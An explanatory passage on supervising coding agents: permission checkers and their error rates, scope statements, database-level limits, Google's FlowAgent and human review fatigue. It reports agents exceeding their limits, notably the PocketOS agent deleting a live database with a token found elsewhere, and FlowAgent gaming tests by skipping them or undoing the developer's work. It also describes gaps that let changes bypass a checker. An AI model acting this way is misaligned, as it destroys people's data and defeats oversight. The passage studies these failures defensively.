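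An agent that could change these files might install harmful software, rewrite its own instructions or switch off a check. The owner can keep the default block, allow the changes, or choose `fallback-to-issue`, which opens a discussion page where a person decides whether to apply them.

Ordinary test files are not on the list, so the default settings would let the shop's agent propose deleting the discount test. The owner can prevent this by naming the only file that the agent may change:

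```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    draft: true
    allowed-files:
      - shop/discount.py
```

The system now rejects any proposal that changes another file, even if it also contains a correct repair. The `draft` setting marks the pull request as unfinished, and the agent can't override it.

The owner can instead list the tests under `excluded-files`. The system then removes any test edits from the proposal and keeps the rest, much as ProofLoom restores a theorem's statement but keeps the new proof. This saves a good repair that came with an unwanted edit. However, excluded files also skip the other two checks, so the owner gets no refusal showing that the agent tried to change a test.

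These settings apply to whole files, so somebody still has to review the code inside `shop/discount.py`. Some systems have another model do part of that review. The reviewer also needs to know whether the tests pass. By default, pull requests from these workflows do not start the repository's automatic tests, so the owner has to set up a trigger.

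## Records and running services: automatic approval of an agent's changes

GitHub's workflow agents edit a copy of the code, so a person can reject a bad change before it reaches the shared repository. Many other tasks have no such copy, so an agent that cancels a computing job, restarts a service or deletes a database row changes the live system immediately.

In an example from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to delete the stale experiment artifacts (stored output files) for a range of ticket numbers. The request didn't say whose artifacts the agent could delete, and some in that range belonged to a colleague. The agent proposed deleting the colleague's artifacts, and an automatic check approved the deletion. When the researchers added to the request that the agent could delete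 only the user's own artifacts, the same check blocked the same deletion.

A validator would not help here, because the stale artifacts are gone either way. A conformance check would need a list of the artifacts the user meant, which the request doesn't provide. According to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to infer it. In the paper's opening example, when asked to tidy up, three of four coding agents deleted a file called `.env.old`.

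### A second model in place of the user

Coding agents have usually asked the user for approval before taking a risky action. But users of Claude Code accept 93% of these requests and gradually stop reading them closely, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A *permission checker* is a second model that answers in the user's place. It compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and either lets it run or refuses it, in which case the agent can try something else.

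Claude Code's version, called auto mode, allows reading and searching without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later through version control. Shell commands and most other actions go to the checker, which first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

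The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the checker to a bad decision. It removed the output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

A checker can make two kinds of error. For each action, let y be 1 if the action is out of scope and 0 if the user authorized it, and let b be 1 if the checker blocks it and 0 if not. Then:

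Miss rate = Σ y(1 − b) / Σ y

False-block rate = Σ (1 − y)b / Σ (1 − y)

The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

Anthropic reports that its checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The checker missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

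Human review can be less reliable than automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the owner of a live database. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for a checker to catch than an ordinary deletion that is wrong only because the object belongs to somebody else. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

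### Requests with a clear goal and unclear limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on those harder cases. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has four kinds of task: canceling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services, deleting artifacts and deleting branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). Each kind has 32 prompts, which combine four levels of vagueness, four widths of target and two levels of risk, for 128 in all. These are the extremes for job cancellation:

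| What varies | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "cancel the stale job" | "my stale job … could use attention" |
| Target | One job, by name | "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without "my" |
| Risk | Development queue | Production queue |

Every prompt comes with a list of targets the agent may change and a list of targets it must preserve. For the narrowest request in the development queue, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The tasks run in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, so no real job is at risk.

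Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes on these tasks, and 142 of them were out of scope. Auto mode approved 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized changes (19.8%).

Of these misses, 51 were changes that the checker never examined. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and artifacts in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list directly, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. OpenCode's planning mode had a similar gap. Among the changes the checker examined, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

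Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure comes from everyday work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The false-block rate also calls for caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), another benchmark for such checks, points out that holding back may be the right decision when a request is this ambiguous.

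### Three checkers on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues gave the 128 tasks to newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They labeled each action with a program that compared the action's targets with the permitted list, whereas Ji and colleagues had used a language model for the labeling.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
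| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorized actions than of the out-of-scope ones, while Claude Code did the opposite. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test gives no evidence that the checkers could distinguish the two kinds of action. The table also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed. The decisions also varied between runs. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16.

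A stronger checker model did not reliably help. When the researchers sent the recorded actions to a more capable model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

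Giving the checker more information did not help much either. The researchers rebuilt Qwen Code's checking procedure to run it with nine models. With only the request and the commands, the procedure missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions. The miss rate was 62% after adding the output of earlier commands, and 59% after adding each target's current owner and status.

The likely reason is that the checkers did not have the rule they were meant to apply. Ji and colleagues describe their lists of permitted targets as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. But of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands. Telling a checker that an artifact belongs to a colleague does not help if the checker has no rule limiting deletion to the user's own artifacts.

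"Miss rate" is a somewhat unfair name for those 132 cases, because the user had left out the rule. A checker could block every action the user hadn't explicitly permitted. Anthropic comes close to this by instructing its checker to count whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized. But if applied strictly, that policy would also block much of the work the user wanted.

### Adding the missing sentence

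The researchers then added a *scope statement* to each request, naming the environment, owner and software component that the objects had to belong to. The statement for one artifact task allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the component `auth`. For branches, the statement named protected branches instead of a component. None of the statements listed the individual objects that the agent could change.

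The three checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement:

| Product | Miss rate without | Miss rate with | False-block rate without | False-block rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell in every product, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance (p = 0.057). This is better than a stricter checker could achieve, since extra caution normally reduces misses but adds false blocks.

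Yang and colleagues took the statements from the same rules that they used to label the actions, so each statement was complete and correct. The figures therefore measure how well a checker can apply a perfect rule. A real user might forget the component or name the wrong environment, and the researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements.

Beno (2026) found a similar effect with general rules, such as one against permanently deleting data, in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. Beno first gave 23 models a one-sentence definition of each rule, then added examples of what it did and did not cover. With the examples, all 23 models caught more hazardous actions, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The strongest models did just as well when Beno replaced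 the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, so they were not just matching words. But this test has the same weakness, because the longer texts contained distinctions that the labelers had used.

The scope statements had an even larger effect on the agents. Each of the three products ran the 128 tasks again with the statements in the requests. In these 384 runs, no agent proposed an action that the researchers labeled out of scope. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes.

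The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to a memory file it had no permission to change. These reruns can't show how good the checkers were, because there was nothing for them to catch.

Somebody still has to supply the statement. A team could write its limits into a permanent policy, a model could draft them, as RevGuard does for documents, or the agent could ask when the scope is unclear. Yang and colleagues recommend asking but did not measure how often an agent would have to interrupt the user.

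### Errors that remain when the rule is clear

A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, so the checker can't determine who owns the job unless it has the output of an earlier query. With scope statements alone, the rebuilt procedure missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, but adding the output reduced that to 4%. Across all tasks, the statements alone reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Once the checker had that rule to apply, the extra information also helped. Adding the output reduced the miss rate to 2%, and then adding the targets' current attributes reduced it to 1%.

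This conflicts with Anthropic's decision to hide command output from its checker to defend against planted instructions. As a compromise, trusted software could look up a few facts, such as the owner and the environment, and pass only those to the checker. Anthropic now does something like this for Git. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, its software gives the checker the repository's current status.

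Codex's checker made a different mistake by approving some actions that it had rated low for authorization. It rates how clearly the user authorized an action and, separately, how much harm the action could do. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, the reasons it gave mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. Software outside the model could prevent this by blocking every action with a low authorization rating, whatever its risk.

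### A token with more power than the task

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them. It ran into a credential problem there and decided to fix it by deleting data on a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That volume held the live database. The agent used an API token (a key that gives a program access to an online service) that it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds.

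PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's design as well as the agent. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane saying that PocketOS had made the token only to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could delete anything. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that it was not obvious which one to choose.

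Three different limits were involved:

| Limit | What it covered |
|---|---|
| What the user had authorized | A routine task in staging |
| What PocketOS had made the token for | Adding and removing web domains |
| What the token allowed | Everything in the account, including deleting the live database |

Railway's server could check only the last of these. The token was valid, so the server carried out the deletion. A credential determines what its holder can do but contains no information about what anyone asked for.

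Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands without an explicit request. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. However, if the agent read the rule literally, the rule did not cover deleting a volume, because that is not a Git command.

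A permission checker might have stopped the agent earlier. Anthropic's engineers had seen an agent search for other tokens after a login error, and their checker is supposed to block such searches, though it can miss one. Even then, a token restricted to staging should have made it impossible for the agent to delete the live database, whatever it guessed.

Even a token limited to staging would have allowed more than the task required, because the agent could still have deleted the staging database. Railway's narrower tokens restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab does not describe a token that covers only one kind of operation, such as changing domains, although a separate login system for outside apps has finer permissions.

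PocketOS got its data back two days later. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in touch. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A delay gives people time to notice an unauthorized deletion, though it doesn't stop an agent from requesting one. It would not help with a canceled job, which may lose hours of unfinished work.

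### Where to put each limit

These cases suggest that the user or team should first state whose objects the agent may change, of what type and in which environment. They should then enforce as many of these limits as they can through the credential or the database, and leave a model to judge only the rest.

Stating only one of the three is not enough. Yang and colleagues cite *Intent Contracts*, in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues clarified only the environment in their requests. Agents still changed the wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs where they changed anything.

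The environment is usually the easiest part to enforce, because testing and production can use separate credentials. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a customer's production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by automatically separating development and production databases.

Separate credentials help only if the agent can't find a more powerful one, as an agent did at PocketOS. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a vault that keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent names the service it needs, and the vault makes the authenticated request. This prevents the agent from reusing a token elsewhere, but somebody still has to decide which requests the vault should accept.

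An agent that only answers questions about a database doesn't need write access. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that opens its database connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects a deletion even if the model writes one. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends accounts with read-only rights. A read-only account is safer than a read-only connection because the limit applies to every connection the agent opens.

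Where the agent does have to write, some databases can limit it to particular records. Suppose the experiment artifacts were rows in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. An administrator could turn the scope statement into these rules:

```
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON artifacts TO cleanup_agent;
ALTER TABLE artifacts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_all ON artifacts
  FOR SELECT TO cleanup_agent USING (true);

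CREATE POLICY delete_own ON artifacts
  FOR DELETE TO cleanup_agent
  USING (owner = 'alex' AND lane = 'dev' AND component = 'auth');
```

The agent can now read every row but delete only those that match all three conditions. If it tries to delete a colleague's artifact, PostgreSQL reports zero deleted rows rather than an error, so the agent's software has to check the count. The agent's account must not own the table, because PostgreSQL exempts owners from these policies by default. Other accounts that use the table will need their own policies. PostgreSQL can also restrict updates to particular columns, which would let an agent change a customer's phone number but not their credit limit.

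Databases can also enforce rules about the data, such as a maximum of five students per adviser. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested what happens when such rules appear only in the prompt. The models tried to follow them in very different ways. In the most extreme trial, the generated code locked seven of the database's eight tables against other writers to insert a single row. A rule in the database applies equally to every program that writes to it. But such a rule only checks whether the data is valid, so it would not stop an agent from deleting a colleague's valid records.

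In the artifact example, the database can restrict changes by owner, environment and component. It can't determine which of the user's own artifacts are stale unless somebody defines "stale", for instance as "unused for 90 days". Without a definition, the agent has to judge, and a permission checker or the user can review its choice. If a wrong choice gets past review, the user loses some of their own test files, but the database still protects the colleague's artifacts and the production data.

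## Suggested code fixes at Google: when a person should apply the change

Database rules can allow a change that the user doesn't want, so somebody has to read the change and decide. In recommendation-only mode, no change takes effect until a person applies it.

Google uses this mode for FlowAgent, an agent that repairs failing tests. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Catching Developers in the Flow*.

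### From a failing test to a suggested fix

When a Google developer has prepared a change, a test system runs every test in the company's shared codebase that depends on the edited code. If any of them fail, FlowAgent starts automatically:

1. Filters skip cases that FlowAgent is unlikely to help with, such as tests that were already failing, tests that pass and fail at random, and changes of more than 100 files or 1,000 lines.
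2. The agent, which uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained on Google's code, reads the error messages and the developer's edits. It then edits code and runs tests in a sandbox for up to 30 minutes.
3. The system confirms that the tests pass, because the model may wrongly report that they do.
4. The model writes a short summary of what caused the failure and how the fix works.
5. More filters drop the fix if the developer has edited or submitted the change in the meantime.
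6. The developer sees the summary beside the failed test, can open a diff, and can apply the fix with a click.

The filters in step 5 serve the same purpose as a version check in a shared document. The fix arrives before the developer's change enters the shared codebase, so a mistake at this point is easy to undo.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
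| FlowAgent tried to fix them | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 54% |
| The fix was still current, so the developer saw it | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer opened the diff | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied about 10% of the fixes that FlowAgent offered, mainly because they never opened most of them. They applied 60% of those they opened in their code editor and 38% of those they opened in the code review tool. In interviews, some developers said that they like to adjust a fix before using it, which is easier in the editor.

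FlowAgent took a median of 9.85 minutes to find a fix, and under 26 minutes in 90% of cases. The median developer made the next edit 27 minutes after a test failure, but a quarter of developers did so within 7 minutes. FlowAgent is often too slow for that quarter, which helps explain why the filters dropped 126,310 working fixes as out of date.

### Fixes that pass the tests but are unwanted

Before the launch, three experienced developers reviewed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 test failures and judged 131 of the fixes (67%) correct. The other 64 were wrong or not quite what the code needed, although most had presumably passed the tests, since FlowAgent is designed to discard fixes that fail them. The reviewers did not own the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes.

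Ziftci and colleagues describe several passing fixes that developers turned down. In one, the agent marked the failing test with `@Ignore`, so that it no longer ran. In another, it wrapped the test's check in code that hid the error. In a third, it changed the number of messages a test expected from exactly 2 to "more than 2", when the right answer was exactly 3. The agent also sometimes made the tests pass again by undoing the developer's edits.

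FlowAgent needs permission to edit tests, because a developer who deliberately changes what a program does often has to update them. Its prompt mentions changing expected values. A contract that protected every test would block many good fixes, but a narrower one could forbid skipping a test or undoing the developer's edits. Ziftci and colleagues had relied on prompt instructions to prevent this, but the agent did not always follow them. They are now adding a conformance check that looks for removed tests and reverted work in each fix, though it would still accept "more than 2".

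The paper reports no harm from the 28,554 fixes that developers applied, but it did not measure harm either. It does not count the applied fixes that somebody later reverted or that caused a bug, so the total shows that developers accepted these fixes but not whether they were right to. An unused fix was not always a bad one, since some developers typed the same fix by hand.

### What a reviewed diff has to show

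An ordinary diff lists the changed lines file by file. A reader who gets far enough can spot an added `@Ignore`, but the diff doesn't show an edit's effects elsewhere. For example, changing one line in `clamp` altered theorems that the diff did not list.

Suppose an agent repairs the online shop's discount function and also switches off a refund test that the repair has broken. A more useful diff could begin like this:

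```
OUTSIDE THE EXPECTED AREA
  tests/test_refund.py    1 test now skipped

INSIDE THE EXPECTED AREA
  shop/discount.py        3 lines changed

NOT EDITED, BUT AFFECTED
  shop/invoice.py         new totals on 12 of 40 sample invoices

TESTS        passed   failed   skipped
  before       48        1         0
  after        48        0         1

UNDO         restore the previous version; no data changed
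```

The summary has to cover every object the agent changed, created or deleted, and describe effects instead of commands. In 31 of the 290 incident reports Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the user had approved a command without being able to see what it would do to the files.

Changes outside the expected area should be listed first, so that a hurried reader still sees them. They may include changes the agent had permission to make. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they supervise agents. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too.

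Effects on unedited parts are harder to show. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. It maps how the parts of a program connect and marks what an agent's edit added, modified or removed. If a developer asks for a confirmation email after each catering request, for example, the map can show that the agent also changed the payment code. Twelve developers used the tool on their own projects for a week. It helped them see whether changes had stayed within scope and notice unexpected restructuring, but this is a small group's experience, not a measured detection rate.

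The test results need to include the state before and after the edit. In the shop's case, "no failures" is true but omits the skipped test. The line on undoing the change follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues, who found that people consider both the kind of action and whether they can reverse it.

A reviewer also needs to know why a change was made. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, note that reviewers often lack this information. FlowAgent's summary gives the reason, and several of the developers interviewed said that it saved them from searching through logs. But a model writes the summary from the agent's own record of its work, so it is an explanation, not evidence, and should come after the facts that ordinary software has computed.

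Who gets the diff also matters. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which code reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers and left them open for the code's author. FlowAgent likewise offers its fixes to the author, who knows what the change was meant to do.

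### How well people catch unwanted changes

The studies below give some idea of how reliable human approval is, but none of them planted unwanted changes in AI-written patches and counted how many the reviewers caught.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the task required. People who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But 12 of 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had mentioned, which is harder to defend.

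Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who approved each action individually. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the agent asked.

Judging code is difficult even for professionals. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older study by Le and colleagues in which 35 developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five separate judgments, and all five agreed for only 62.4% of the patches. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers in another study found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. A reviewer who treats passing tests as proof provides no check beyond the validator's.

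Labeling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-written. According to Salerno and colleagues, the developers looked at the labeled code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly.

People also become less attentive as requests repeat. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

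Something similar may happen in code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so these reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, though, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. The study could not rule this out because it did not measure code quality directly.

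### A simple rule for choosing

The choice between applying a fix automatically and recommending it depends on what a mistake would cost and on how much the review helps. The following rule is an illustration, not a tested method. It concerns a fix that has passed the validator and the conformance check:

- p is the chance that the fix is still unwanted
- L is the loss if an unwanted fix takes effect
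- d is the chance that a reviewer catches an unwanted fix
- r is the cost of the review
- w is the cost of the delay

The expected costs are:

Apply automatically: p·L

Recommend: p·(1 − d)·L + r + w

Recommending is therefore cheaper when

p·d·L > r + w

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Suppose that p = 0.02, d = 0.7 and r + w = $15. If L, the cost of an unwanted fix, is $5,000, the review prevents an average loss of $70 per fix, so the agent should only recommend the fix. If L is $200, the review prevents an average loss of $2.80, so applying the fix automatically is cheaper. The two options cost the same when L is about $1,070.

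The loss needed to justify a review depends heavily on p, the share of fixes that are unwanted. If a third were unwanted, as in the trial of FlowAgent before its launch, a loss of only about $65 would justify a review. A stricter conformance check would lower p by rejecting some of the unwanted fixes.

The same quantities show which kinds of change suit each mode:

| Situation | Effect | Better choice |
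|---|---|---|
| The change is hard to undo, such as a payment or a canceled job | L is high | Recommend |
| The validator can't judge the meaning, as with image descriptions or new definitions | p is high | Recommend |
| Nobody can write down the boundary exactly, as with "stale" artifacts | p is high | Recommend |
| The change is easy to undo, and somebody would soon notice a mistake | L is low | Apply |
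| The boundary is exact and the validator is strong, as with proof-only repairs in Isabelle | p is close to zero | Apply |
| The fixes are frequent and alike, with small losses | r and w add up, and d falls | Apply |

Being able to undo a change easily helps little if nobody notices the mistake, as with the shop's hidden refund rule. The frequency of a change is also a poor reason to automate it if it could do serious damage.

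The rule doesn't count good fixes that a reviewer wrongly rejects or never opens, which were common with FlowAgent. It also compares only two ways of using the agent. In the $5,000 example, recommending still costs an average of $45 per fix: $30 for missed mistakes and $15 for the review and delay. If a fix is worth less than that to the owner, neither option is worthwhile.

### When review becomes a formality

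A common objection is that people will approve whatever the agent proposes, so the review only records that somebody agreed. That would make d in the rule close to zero. If reviewers catch 13.6% of unwanted fixes, the overall rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the review in the $5,000 example prevents an average loss of $13.60, which is less than the $15 it costs.

The rule then favors applying the fix automatically, but that doesn't make it safe. The expected loss is $100 per fix without a review and about $86 with one, before the cost of the review. The owner would do better to lower L with backups and delayed deletion, lower p with a tighter contract, or have a person make the repair.

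A high approval rate doesn't prove that review has become a formality. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's more recent figures, but most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users see far fewer plans than commands, so they may have the information and the patience to object.

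A tired developer can ignore a FlowAgent fix, because it has no effect unless the developer applies it. A permission request, by contrast, holds up the work until the user answers, which gives a tired user a reason to approve it. Developers applied fewer than half of the FlowAgent fixes they opened, which suggests that they were making real choices.

The objection is strongest where the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

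Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Both results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and the company had also added automated reviews.

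Automated reviews don't fully replace attentive people either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received review comments written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

A team can test its own review by planting faults. It could occasionally add a skipped test to a suggested fix, block that fix from reaching the shared code, and record whether the reviewer objects. This gives a direct estimate of d. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Applying trivial fixes automatically may help as well, because reviewers would have fewer requests to read and could pay more attention to the ones that could do damage.

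### Suggested edits to a support runbook

The same choice arises outside code. A *runbook* is a set of instructions for handling faults in a running service, such as which logs to check after an alarm. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested an agent with a team of eight engineers who took turns handling faults in an online data service. The study lasted 17 weeks and covered 232 incidents.

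For the first eight weeks, the agent only advised. It read each new support ticket, looked up the runbook and posted a diagnosis, usually within about a minute. In the remaining nine weeks, it also reviewed each ticket after the engineers had closed it, comparing its first diagnosis with what they had done. It treated any difference as a possible gap in the runbook and suggested an edit. An engineer could then turn the suggestion into a change request for a colleague to review.

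No test can show whether a new runbook instruction is right, though it would be easy to limit the agent to the runbook's files. A mistake might go unnoticed until somebody follows the instruction during an outage. The agent also relies on the runbook, so its own errors could mislead it later. D'Antonio and Xie warn that an agent with access to its own wrong advice will repeat it, and they recommend cutting off that access.

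In one case, the agent suggested checking a log file that did not exist in that part of the system. It had apparently copied the step from another service's instructions. A reviewer noticed and discarded the edit. D'Antonio and Xie say the reviews kept all incorrect information out of the runbook, but don't describe an independent check that would have found errors the reviewers missed.

The suggestions did not lead to more frequent updates. The weekly tables list 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase, and 21 changes for 155 tickets once the agent began suggesting edits. The text gives 28 as the total for the whole study, which doesn't match the tables. The study had no control group, and the runbook may have needed fewer changes by then. But the engineers also made few updates in their busiest weeks. In two consecutive weeks with a total of 48 tickets, they made only two updates.

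An agent can write suggestions with almost no effort, but an engineer has to spend time on each one. D'Antonio and Xie expect people to start ignoring the suggestions if there are too many, and they propose combining minor edits into one weekly request for each runbook.
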